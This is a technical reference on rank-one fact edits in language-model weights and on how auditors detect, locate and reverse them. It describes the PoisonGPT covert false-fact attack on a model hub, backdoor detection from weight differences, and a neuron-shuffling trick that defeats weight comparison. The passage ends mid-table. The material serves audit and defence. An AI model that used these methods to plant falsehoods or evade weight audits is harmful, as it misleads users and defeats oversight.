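# Detecting, attributing and reversing rank-one edits in model weights

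## Rank-one fact edits and what an auditor can inspect

A rank-one edit changes a language model's answer about one fact by adding the product of a column vector and a row vector to one of the model's weight matrices. These matrices hold the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, of which there are usually billions. The model's size, speed and file format stay the same, and so do most of its other answers. Researchers developed rank-one edits, and a wider family of methods called knowledge editing, because retraining a whole model to correct one outdated fact is far too expensive. Someone can also use the same procedure to plant a false fact in a model and pass the model on, so anyone who downloads weights from a stranger has a reason to check them.

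### Facts, keys and values

The editing literature represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, as in (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). A prompt supplies the subject and the relation ("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"), and a model that has learned the fact continues with the object. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. If an editor replaces Paris with Rome, Paris is the original object and Rome is the edited object.

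Associations of this kind run in one direction. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the rank-one method ROME, points out that changing both "The Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark" and "Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle" takes two separate edits. An auditor who asks about a fact in the other direction can therefore miss an edit.

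The models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that refine one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token separately. In its basic form, the MLP contains two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, produces an intermediate vector. The second, the output matrix, converts that intermediate vector into what the MLP adds to the token's vector. ROME and related methods change this second matrix, which papers label W_proj, W_out or W_V.

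That choice has an experimental basis. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements. They corrupted the subject with random noise, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones recovered the answer. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the effect of the MLPs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. If they are right, an editor can choose the layer, and an auditor has to search a range of them.

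The vector that enters the output matrix at the last token of the subject is the key, and the vector that comes out is the value. On this view, the matrix works as a memory that takes a key representing "Eiffel Tower" and returns a value carrying what the model has stored about the tower. In this reference, W has one row per output coordinate and one column per key coordinate, so W times a key gives a value. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the key to the left of the matrix in its equations, so its rows are columns here.

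### The ROME update

ROME replaces W by W + ΔW, where

ΔW = r aᵀ, with r = v* − W k* and a = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k* | The key of the edited subject, which ROME averages over short random texts that end with the subject's name |
| v* | The value that makes the model produce the edited object; the editor computes it beforehand |
| W k* | The value that the unedited matrix returns for the subject |
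| r | The residual: the gap between the value the editor needs and the value the matrix gave before. A column vector, as long as the output |
| C | The key covariance matrix, a summary of the keys that ordinary text produces; Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia |
| a | The subject's key, corrected by C and rescaled. As the row vector aᵀ it decides which inputs the edit affects |

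The new matrix sends k* to v*. The denominator of a makes aᵀk* equal to 1, so (W + r aᵀ)k* = W k* + r = W k* + v* − W k* = v*.

For any other key x, the edit shifts the output by r times the scalar aᵀx. This scalar is near zero when x has little in common with k* after the correction by C, so the output barely changes. It can be larger when x belongs to a closely related subject, in which case the edit also changes that subject's output. For an auditor, it matters that a depends only on the subject's key and C, and that only r depends on the new answer.

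A toy case with two-dimensional keys and values shows the arithmetic. Let W = [3 0; 0 1], where the semicolon separates rows, and let C be the identity matrix. The subject's key is k* = (0, 1), for which W returns (0, 1). If a value pointing up means Paris and one pointing down means Rome, the editor might compute v* = (0, −9). Then r = (0, −10), a = (0, 1), ΔW = [0 0; 0 −10], and the edited matrix is [3 0; 0 −9]. The edited matrix returns (0, −9) for the subject and still returns (3, 0) for the unrelated key (1, 0).

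Real edits come close to this ideal but don't reach it. To measure how close, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with rephrasings and with prompts about neighbouring subjects. On 2,000 of these records, with one edit at a time in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the edited object became more probable than the original in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the prompt was a paraphrase. For neighbouring subjects, where the original object is the correct answer, it was the more probable of the two in 78.9% of cases after the edit, down from 83.0% in the untouched model. A cruder test, based on the question-answering set zsRE that editing researchers also use, does not detect this loss. Accuracy on an unrelated fact in GPT-2 XL was 24.2% both before and after editing. Meng and colleagues consider that score insensitive because it draws on such a wide range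 of facts, while damage tends to occur around related subjects.

This reference later returns to two newer methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, as harder cases. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which is designed to edit thousands of facts at once. MEMIT fits all the facts by least squares and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), whereas ROME enforces its one fact as an equality constraint (*A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, 2024). *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) projects the update onto the null space of the keys that represent preserved knowledge, that is, onto directions in which those keys have almost no component. The edited matrix therefore returns practically the same values for those keys as before.

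For a single fact, both formulas still add a rank-one matrix to each layer they edit. For a batch of facts, the rank of the added matrix can be as high as the number of facts.

### Rank and singular components

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. ΔW has rank one by construction. In a real model, W and W + ΔW both have ranks in the thousands or close to it, so nobody can find an edit just by computing the rank of the edited matrix.

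Singular value decomposition splits any matrix M into such products in an orderly way:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ > 0.

Here n is the rank. The columns uᵢ all have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and the same holds for the vᵢ. The numbers σᵢ, the singular values, measure the size of each piece, and each product σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ is one singular component. A bottom-rank approximation, a term from Youssef and colleagues, is the matrix that remains after dropping the k largest components. (The letter k alone is a count here, unrelated to the key k*.)

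The edited toy matrix [3 0; 0 −9] has two components, [0 0; 0 −9] with singular value 9 and [3 0; 0 0] with singular value 3. Dropping the larger one gives the bottom-rank approximation for k = 1, [3 0; 0 0]. For the edited subject, this matrix returns (0, 0), so the cut removes Rome but does not restore Paris, for which the original matrix returned (0, 1). This happens because the dropped component is the sum of the update [0 0; 0 −10] and the original matrix's entry of 1 in the same position, and the cut removes both.

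If the 3 in the original matrix were 12 instead, the edited matrix would be [12 0; 0 −9], and the edit would be only the second-largest component. Removing the largest component (k = 1) would then destroy a legitimate association and leave the false fact in place. Whether an edit is the largest component depends on its size relative to the components already in the matrix.

A two-by-two matrix exaggerates the loss of the original answer. In a real model, many components respond to the same key. Youssef and colleagues hypothesize that the smaller ones may still encode the original object after the largest are removed.

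### Covert edits on public hubs

Hugging Face, the best-known hub for open models, lets users download a model, modify it and upload the result under a new name. In 2023 the company Mithril Security used it to show what a covert edit could look like. *PoisonGPT*, the company's own account by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they took GPT-J-6B from the page of its developer, EleutherAI, and applied ROME. Their request was a few lines long, with "first man who landed on the moon" as the subject and Yuri Gagarin as the new object. They uploaded the result to a repository under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the original. The edited and original models differed by 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language.

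That last figure is weaker evidence than the account suggests. A benchmark for toxic language would not be expected to detect a changed fact about the history of space flight, so the near-identical score mostly confirms that ROME left the rest of the model in working order. Huynh and Hardouin also write that the model operates accurately for every prompt except the target, which is a stronger claim than the CounterFact measurements on the same base model support. Their broader point, that a general benchmark will usually miss an edit to a single fact, is sounder, because no benchmark can include a question for every fact that somebody might alter.

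Mithril's account of the attack advertises AICert, its planned tool for cryptographically proving where a model comes from, and Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the attack a proof of concept and a "promotional stunt". According to Vice, the model's page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not reveal the planted falsehood. Users downloaded the model over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the repository. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that those users probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and that use in a real product was unlikely. The look-alike name was the weaker part of the attack, because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its real page and a victim would have had to mistype the name. Hugging Face's spokeswoman disputed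 Mithril's framing but conceded that current methods of examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour.

In *Position*, a paper in the position track of the machine-learning conference ICML, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) build a general argument around such cases. Editing tools are free, easy to use and need little compute. An editor needs only one example per fact, and MEMIT writes ten facts into a seven-billion-parameter Llama model in under three minutes. Other researchers have already used these tools to insert backdoors and biased statements, weaken safety training and spread misinformation among groups of communicating models. Model hubs do not verify what an uploader did to a model. Few people consider that a model may have been edited, so a user who encounters a planted falsehood will probably blame the ordinary unreliability of language models.

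Their central scenario is subtler than a misspelt name. Somebody fine-tunes a model on news articles, inserts an edit, and publishes the result as an improved summariser. The model does summarise news better, which gives people a reason to download it.

The position paper answers three objections. One is that editing damages models, since some single ROME edits make a model collapse and long sequences of edits make it forget. Youssef and colleagues reply that improved implementations avoid most of this. The objection seems weak anyway for a covert edit of one fact, because an attacker can test the result and try again. Another objection is that most people use proprietary models, whose weights outsiders cannot change. In response, Youssef and colleagues point to journalists and privacy-conscious organisations that run open models on their own machines, to their readers, and to employees with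 access to proprietary weights.

The objection that seems hardest to dismiss is that language models already contain errors and biases, so editing adds nothing new. Youssef and colleagues answer that existing checks look for systematic patterns, which a targeted edit may not show. That is a good argument about detection, but the extra harm from one more false statement depends on what the statement is. The paper rates how vulnerable different groups of users are but does not measure harm.

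The attacks on record so far are demonstrations. The position paper's overview of malicious uses consists of research papers, and PoisonGPT was a staged attack that its makers announced themselves. Neither these accounts nor Vice's report describes an attacker secretly editing a model that other people then relied on. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because hubs do not look for edits and a victim is unlikely to recognise one. ROME's inventors had already warned in their 2022 paper that direct editing could be used to add malicious misinformation or bias to a model.

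### Three questions and three levels of access

An auditor with a suspect model wants to know whether anybody edited it, where the edit is, which fact it changed, and whether the original answer can be restored. The answers are partly independent, since a test may show that a layer looks abnormal without identifying the fact, and a repair may remove an edit that nobody has identified. Even firm evidence of an edit doesn't establish the motive, because the publisher may have corrected an outdated fact in good faith. Youssef and colleagues suggest in the position paper that hubs award a badge to publishers who declare their edits, which would at least make undeclared edits easier to notice.

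How far an auditor gets depends mainly on what is available for inspection.

**Suspect and original weights.** The auditor has the suspect model and a trusted copy of its weights from before any edit. Subtracting one from the other, matrix by matrix, gives ΔW itself. If only one matrix was edited, it stands out because all the others are identical. The position paper lists ROME's single-matrix change among the method's dangers because so small a change is hard to notice, but that concern doesn't apply when the original is available. This comparison would have exposed PoisonGPT, since the genuine GPT-J-6B was a free download from the same hub. The news summariser is harder to audit because fine-tuning may have changed many matrices, which would make the edit difficult to distinguish from legitimate changes. Restoring the original weights would remove the edit, but also the improvement the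 user wanted the model for.

An auditor who has only the suspect weights can open the file, run the model, read its internal states and decompose its matrices, but has no clean copy to compare. This happens when the publisher does not name the base model or never released it. Youssef and colleagues address this case in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, where they assume the auditor has the model's edited parameters but neither the original version of the edited matrix nor any part of the edited fact. A published training recipe would not let the auditor recreate the original weights exactly. Huynh and Hardouin note that, cost aside, randomness in hardware and software makes this practically impossible.

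When a model runs on someone else's server, the auditor sees only the text it returns and perhaps the next-token probabilities. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), from the same group as the tracing paper, distinguishes this case from full access to the internal states. It adds that if the provider hides the probabilities, an auditor could in principle estimate them by sampling the same prompt many times. These probabilities are useful because edited answers tend to come with unusually high confidence. But the auditor must already suspect a particular fact to ask about it, and there is no obvious limit to the number of facts worth asking about. The auditor also can't repair the weights. The position paper lists finding prompts that would bring back the original answer in such a model as a task for future research.

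## Comparing a suspect model with its original weights

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the original weights can find an edit by subtracting them from the suspect model's weights. It is harder to obtain the right copy and to rule out other reasons for the differences between the two sets of weights.

### Finding the right original

A publisher usually names the base model, and the auditor downloads that model from its developer's page. The fastest comparison uses hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different code. If a suspect file has the same hash as the developer's file, the two are identical and nobody has edited the model since its release. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, describes how the signing framework Sigstore uses hashes. The publisher's software hashes the file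 and signs the hash, and the user's software hashes the downloaded file and checks the signature.

A different hash is much less informative, because it can result from an edit, from honest fine-tuning, or from saving the same weights in another file format. A valid signature from someone other than the developer doesn't rule out tampering either. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who tampers with a model while converting it can sign the result just as validly as an honest converter. Hugging Face's own checks have a different purpose. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), the hub scans for malware, leaked secrets and unsafe pickle files (a Python format that can run code when a user loads it). *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), the report of an industry meeting, lists as an open question how anyone can know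 that a copy of Llama on Hugging Face really is Llama.

The model named as the original may also be the wrong one, even through an honest mistake. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, checked for this using the cosine between two sets of weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine was at least 0.99 for seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and 0.20 to 0.60 for models with heavy extra training in code or mathematics. One fine-tuned version of the open model OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base. Its real parent was a checkpoint that the developers had published only as a side branch. The difference between the fine-tuned model and the wrong base had singular values much like those of a real fine-tune, so checking them would not have revealed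 the mistake.

*ZipLLM* (2025) reports the same contrast in individual weights. Three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B stayed close to their base, while models from the Mistral family differed from it far more. A ROME edit alters only one of many matrices and barely changes the cosine similarity, so a low value means either extensive further training or the wrong original.

### Subtracting and decomposing

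The auditor next subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's weights and lists the matrices that differ. A ROME edit changes one MLP output matrix, while a MEMIT edit changes the MLP output matrices of several neighbouring layers.

A singular value decomposition of each difference then gives the number of directions in which the matrix changed. For ROME, the difference is r aᵀ, which has one nonzero singular value, the length of r times the length of a. Its singular vectors are r and a scaled to length one, possibly both with reversed sign. In the toy case, where the difference was [0 0; 0 −10], the singular values are 10 and 0.

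Ordinary training hardly ever produces this pattern. Each training token adds its own column-times-row product to the change in a matrix, and thousands of tokens push the weights in many directions. Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples and measured the top direction's share of the sum of squared singular values in each difference. The share averaged 4.2%, compared with 100% for a ROME edit before rounding. The most concentrated differences in the study came from training SmolLM2-360M on text with scrambled word order, but even there the share was only 21%.

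Reinforcement learning also spreads its changes widely. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model and finds that the ten largest singular values account for only 10 to 19% of the squared difference in each layer. The change is almost equally large in 62 of the 64 layers. It is therefore strong evidence of a ROME-style edit if only one MLP output matrix has changed and the difference has a single dominant singular value.

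An auditor has to subtract the original matrix from the suspect one before decomposing. Decomposing both full matrices and comparing their singular values may reveal very little, because the original matrix dominates both results. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports that the singular values of Llama 3 8B before and after fine-tuning overlapped substantially, and only the largest ones increased. Altaf reports that adding random changes to Qwen3-0.6B cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5% to between 4 and 6%, but changed the effective rank, a common summary of the singular values, by only half a percent.

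### Counting the facts in a batch edit

For a batch of N facts, let K be the matrix with the N keys as its columns, and R the matrix with the N residuals as its columns. MEMIT's change to a layer is then

ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹.

In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove that ΔW has rank N if the keys are linearly independent and the residuals are too. The inverse on the right has full rank, so multiplying by it doesn't change the rank of the product. Because the keys are independent, Kᵀ can output every possible list of N numbers, and because the residuals are independent, R maps different lists to different outputs. The outputs of ΔW therefore span exactly N dimensions. The same argument works for AlphaEdit if the keys remain independent after its projection.

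Sun and colleagues justify the assumption by the size of the vectors. Keys and residuals have thousands of coordinates, so one key or residual is unlikely to be an exact linear combination of the others unless N approaches that number. The likely exception is a batch with several facts about one subject. GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the words after a subject cannot affect its key. Two prompts that open with "Marie Curie" give the same key, so the two facts add only one to the rank. If different words come before the name, the keys differ slightly, and the extra singular value may be very small. It seems safest to treat the rank as the minimum number of edited facts. Adding up the ranks of different layers would count facts more than once, because MEMIT writes the same facts into each of them.

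### Rounding and quantization

Stored weights have limited precision, which makes these counts less exact. Many published models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, apart. If an edit moves such a weight by less than half that distance, about 0.00006, rounding returns it to its old value. Larger changes survive, but the edited weight is rounded to the nearest bfloat16 number. The stored difference is then r aᵀ plus a matrix of small rounding errors, which has many tiny singular values.

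Auditors need the numerical rank of the difference between the two weight matrices, which is the number of singular values above a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is close to zero, a rounded rank-one edit can appear to have a rank in the hundreds or thousands. A rough calculation suggests that a sensible tolerance avoids this in most cases. In a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384 weights, independent rounding errors of up to 0.00006 have a largest singular value of about 0.007. An edit that typically changes each weight by 0.0003 has a singular value of about 2.5, more than 300 times as large. The auditor can look for such a gap in the list of singular values and count the values above it.

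Stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, does not require choosing a tolerance. It is 1 for a rank-one matrix, and rounding barely changes it. In Altaf's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, it averaged about 125 for the MLP output matrices, out of a possible 896. It can be misleading for a batch edit, because one strong edit among many weak ones also brings it close to 1.

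Rounding distorts small updates the most. In Altaf's first training runs, which kept the weights in bfloat16 throughout, 77 to 98% of the weights never changed. In the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, 52% of the entries in the published difference are exactly zero, and only 3% of the singular values exceed the largest one produced by simulated rounding. If the original is in 32-bit precision and the suspect is in bfloat16, every matrix will differ a little. Rounding the original to bfloat16 before subtracting removes the differences caused by this mismatch.

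Quantization, which compresses weights to a few bits each so that models run on ordinary computers, is a more serious obstacle. An auditor could quantize the trusted original in the same way and check whether the files match. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for such models. None recorded the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings used to make the files. In a trial with four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published details alone. Once they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each matrix, seven of eight target files matched bit for bit on standard x86 processors. The comparison must start from the developer's own weights, because a file quantized from an edited model will also match if the auditor starts from the edited weights.

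When exact reproduction fails, the auditor can convert the compressed weights back to ordinary numbers and subtract the original weights, but this introduces errors in every matrix. If the quantization steps are 0.006 wide, fifty times the bfloat16 spacing, the largest singular value of the errors in the example above rises to about 0.34. An edit of size 2.5 would still stand out, but a much weaker one would not.

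### Innocent low-rank differences

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a very popular form of fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product serves as an update to it. Publishers often merge this product into the weights before release, which leaves a low-rank difference from the original, often of rank 8 or 16. A low-rank difference therefore does not prove a fact edit, so the auditor also has to consider how many matrices changed and of which type.

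| Origin of the difference | Matrices that differ | Singular values of each difference |
|---|---|---|
| ROME edit of one fact | One MLP output matrix | One large, the rest rounding errors |
| MEMIT or AlphaEdit edit of N facts | MLP output matrices, usually in a few neighbouring layers | Usually N, then rounding errors |
| Merged LoRA adapter of rank q | Usually the same types of matrix in most layers | At most q, then rounding errors |
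| Full fine-tune | Nearly all | A few strong ones and a long tail |
| Copy in lower precision | All converted matrices | Many small ones without a clear gap |
| Wrong original | Nearly all | Similar to a full fine-tune, but the cosine of the weights is near 0 |

These patterns can overlap. A rank-one LoRA adapter trained on a single MLP output matrix would look like a ROME edit by every criterion in the table. If the adapter taught the model only one fact, the distinction would matter little to the auditor.

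### An edit inside a fine-tuned model

In a case like the tampered news summariser, the difference in the edited layer is F + r aᵀ, where F is the change from fine-tuning. If the edit is much larger than every singular component of F, the top component of the sum will lie close to r aᵀ. If they are similar in size, the decomposition mixes them and no single component equals the edit. (Fine-tuning after an edit may also alter the edit itself.)

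A component that rises above random noise isn't necessarily a rank-one edit. In the thirteen released pairs that Altaf measured, an average of between 22 and 243 singular values per matrix exceeded the largest one expected from a random matrix of the same size. Comparing the same type of matrix across layers looks more promising. If fine-tuning changes most layers about equally, as in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, a layer whose largest singular value far exceeds those of its neighbours deserves a closer look.

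Recent research on reading such differences deals mainly with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and keep the top 20 singular directions of two matrices in each layer, the attention output and the MLP output. They monitor the running model and flag any prompt whose internal states align with one of these directions more than those of normal text do. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, this method flagged 93 to 100% of triggered prompts and fewer than 1% of harmless ones. For three models trained to forget certain topics, it flagged between 36 and 95% of prompts about those topics. In one backdoored model, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts was only the twelfth largest in its matrix, so an auditor who inspects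 only the top direction may miss the backdoor.

The monitor needs someone to enter a revealing prompt. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, instead translate the singular directions into ranked lists of words by estimating how a small change at each layer affects the final output, averaged over ordinary text. In 11 of 12 settings with backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, the best weight-based variant placed a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten. Some of the backdoored models were also trained to behave like the base model on prompts without the trigger. This defeated methods that compare the two models' internal states or outputs on ordinary text, but hardly affected the best weight-based variant. A fact edit also leaves a model's behaviour on ordinary text largely unchanged, so comparing weights is probably the better way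 to find one too.

There are two reasons for caution. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored the lists by looking for a word they had chosen in advance, which a real auditor wouldn't know. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so those two reflected the fine-tuning data and not the backdoor.

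Petrowitsch and colleagues also found a way to defeat weight comparison. The intermediate coordinates of an MLP have no natural order, so an attacker can shuffle them in both of its matrices without changing the model's answers. Subtracting the original weights then produces large, meaningless differences. The shuffle seems reversible for a plain ROME edit, because ROME doesn't change the MLP's first matrix. An auditor can match the shuffled rows of that matrix to the original rows, undo the shuffle in both matrices and subtract again.

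In the simplest case, only one matrix has changed, and its difference from the original has one large singular value. The auditor then knows which layer was edited and can undo the edit by copying the original matrix back, without learning which fact it changed. The difference doesn't contain the subject's name, only a key distorted by C and a residual. To judge the motive, the auditor would at least need to identify the fact.

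## Recovering the edited subject and prompt from the weight difference

With an estimate of C, an auditor can undo the distortion of the subject's key in the weight difference. Sun and colleagues do this with KSTER (KeySpaceReconsTruction-then-EntropyReduction). Because KSTER cannot turn a key into a name, the auditor must supply a list of candidate subjects and check whose keys match the difference, then test candidate prompts to find the one the edit affected most. The auditor gets the original answer from the original model. KSTER therefore needs both sets of weights, whereas Youssef and colleagues infer the edited object from the edited weights alone.

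### Undoing the distortion

In a ROME edit, every row of ΔW is a multiple of aᵀ, and a points in the direction of C⁻¹k*. The factor C⁻¹ turns the rows away from directions that are common in ordinary text, which limits side effects. Multiplying the difference by C cancels this factor:

ΔW C = r k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*).

Every row is now a multiple of the key itself. The auditor doesn't know r, but r only sets each row's length and sign.

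Suppose C = [4 0; 0 1], k* = (1, 1) and r = (3, −1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25 and a = (0.2, 0.8), so the edit adds ΔW = [0.6 2.4; −0.2 −0.8]. The auditor has two candidates, the true subject with key (1, 1) and another subject with key (0, 1), and scores each by the absolute cosine between its key and the rows of ΔW.

| Candidate key | Score with the rows of ΔW | Score with the rows of ΔW C |
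|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the true subject | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1), another subject | 0.97 | 0.71 |

The raw rows match the wrong subject better because C⁻¹ shrank the first coordinate of the key to a quarter of its size. Multiplying ΔW by C gives ΔW C = [2.4 2.4; −0.8 −0.8], and both rows lie exactly along (1, 1).

For a MEMIT batch with key matrix K and residual matrix R, Sun and colleagues rewrite the update using the Woodbury identity, a standard formula for matrix inverses:

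Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹ = (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹.

To check it, multiply both sides by I + KᵀC⁻¹K on the left and by C + KKᵀ on the right. Both sides become Kᵀ + KᵀC⁻¹KKᵀ. It follows that

ΔW C = R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ Kᵀ.

Each row on the right is a weighted sum of the edited keys, so it lies in their span. If the keys are linearly independent and the residuals are too, the rows span the same space as the keys. The auditor can then recover that space but not the individual keys, because the unknown R mixes them. With a list of candidate subjects, the auditor can still test whether each subject's key lies in that space.

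AlphaEdit needs a different correction. Its update is R (I + KᵀPK)⁻¹KᵀP, where P is AlphaEdit's null-space projection. The update's rows already lie in the span of the projected keys, so the auditor skips the multiplication by C and applies P to each candidate's key. The part of a key that P removes can't be recovered, because two sets of keys that differ only in that part produce the same update, as Sun and colleagues prove.

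Earlier research used the same kind of check to recover training text from gradients, the weight changes computed from a piece of text. *DAGER* (2024) shows that the gradient of one attention matrix spans the same space as the token vectors that entered it, provided there are fewer tokens than dimensions and the gradient at the matrix's output has full rank. It then measures how far each candidate vector lies from that space. The list of candidate tokens can be complete because the vocabulary is fixed, but there is no complete list of possible subjects. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) describes a successor, TIGER, that combines several layers and is more robust to noise. KSTER uses only one layer, although MEMIT writes its facts into several, so combining layers may improve KSTER too.

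### Ranking candidate subjects

KSTER takes the number of facts N from the rank of the difference, decomposes ΔW C and keeps its N leading right singular vectors as the columns of a matrix V. These columns span the same space as the edited keys. Each candidate subject then goes into a generic template, "The mother tongue of {} is {}", and the original model processes the text up to the edited layer. The vector k at the subject's last token is the candidate's key, and its score is

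ρ = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖.

The score is 1 if the key lies in the span and 0 if it is orthogonal to the span. The N candidates with the highest scores are the predicted subjects. For a single ROME edit, ρ is the absolute cosine from the example.

When an edit covers several layers, KSTER uses the shallowest of them. The edit changes nothing before that layer's output matrix, so the original and suspect models produce the same keys there.

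The template does not have to match the editor's prompt, or even make sense for the subject. Sun and colleagues placed the names of ten famous people in ten different templates and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced very similar keys for the same person each time. More than half of the model's attention went to the subject's tokens. In a test with five generic templates and batches of 100 edits, KSTER recovered 93% to 99% of the edited subjects.

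The span also remains small compared with the full key space. Keys in Llama-3-8B have 14,336 coordinates, so a random vector would score only about 0.08 against the span of 100 keys. Real keys resemble each other more than random vectors do, which raises the scores of wrong candidates but still leaves a lot of room between them and the scores of correct ones.

Sun and colleagues prove that KSTER returns exactly the edited subjects under four assumptions: the candidate list contains all of them, the keys and residuals are linearly independent, C is invertible, and under the generic template every edited subject's key lies closer to the span than any other candidate's key does. The last assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. The proof does establish that the auditor recovers the right span, but experiments must test whether the keys of real edited subjects lie closer to it than those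 of other candidates.

The theory ignores rounding, which could matter here. C is largest in the directions that ordinary text uses most, so multiplying by it can enlarge small rounding errors in those directions more than it enlarges the edit. For weights stored in bfloat16, it is probably safer to decompose ΔW first, discard the components below the gap in its singular values, and then multiply by C.

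### Ranking candidate prompts

The subject alone doesn't reveal the fact, since an edit to "Marie Curie" could concern her birthplace or her profession. To find the prompt, Sun and colleagues use the unusual confidence of edited answers. They measure uncertainty by the Shannon entropy H of the next-token probabilities, which is near zero when the model is almost sure of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. For each candidate prompt, filled with the recovered subject, they compute

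score = (H_before − H_after) / (H_after + ε),

where H_before comes from the original model, H_after from the suspect model, and ε = 10⁻⁹ prevents division by zero. This is the relative entropy reduction.

If the edit lowers the entropy for a prompt from 3 to 0.1, the score is 29. If it lowers the entropy from 3 to 0.5, the score is only 5, although the reductions are similar (2.9 and 2.5). Dividing by the suspect model's entropy strongly favours prompts that this model answers with near certainty. It can also mislead, because a reduction from 0.02 to 0.001 scores 19 even though the original model was already almost certain.

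Once the auditor has a subject and a prompt, they can query the original model to get the original object and the suspect model to get the edited object. If the two outputs match, the auditor has probably picked the wrong subject or prompt.

### Results for single edits and batches

Sun and colleagues tested KSTER on GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They drew the facts from the first 2,000 records of CounterFact or zsRE, used the subjects of those records as candidates, and assembled a pool of 1,000 prompts. They repeated each experiment five times.

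For single ROME edits, KSTER ranked the true subject first every time, in all three models and on both data sets. But each combination of model and data set covers only five edits, and a method that works 55% of the time would succeed on all five about 5% of the time. The thirty edits together are better evidence, because a method that works 90% of the time would succeed on all thirty only about 4% of the time, if the edits were independent.

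Recovering the prompt was less certain. On CounterFact, the true prompt ranked first for three of five ROME edits in GPT-J, three in Llama and one in Qwen, but it was always in the top twenty. On zsRE, it was in the top twenty for all five edits in GPT-J, four in Llama and three in Qwen. These samples are too small to compare the models. For a single edit, a person could still read and try out a list of twenty prompts.

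Subject recall (the share of edited subjects among the N that KSTER returned) ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 across batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. With 100 edits and about 2,000 candidates, guessing would give 0.05.

Sun and colleagues compared this with a baseline that uses only the two models' outputs. The baseline inserts each candidate's name into the generic template, runs both models on it, and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-token distributions, which measures how much the two distributions differ. It then returns the N candidates with the largest divergence. The baseline can work even when the template is about a different relation from the edited one, because the edit adds its residual at the subject's last token whatever words follow.

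For single ROME edits, the baseline found the subject in 29 of 30 cases, so access to the weights made almost no difference. The baseline did worse on larger batches. With 100 edits, its recall was 0.86 to 0.96 on GPT-J but 0.43 to 0.69 on the other two models. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to the edits' overlapping effects on the outputs.

The following table shows recall for MEMIT batches of 100 edits. The last two columns give the share of cases in which the true prompt or the original answer was recovered within the first 1, 5 and 20 prompts.

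| Data set and model | Subject, from weights | Subject, from outputs | Prompt (1 / 5 / 20) | Original answer (1 / 5 / 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.50 / 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.35 / 0.64 / 0.78 |
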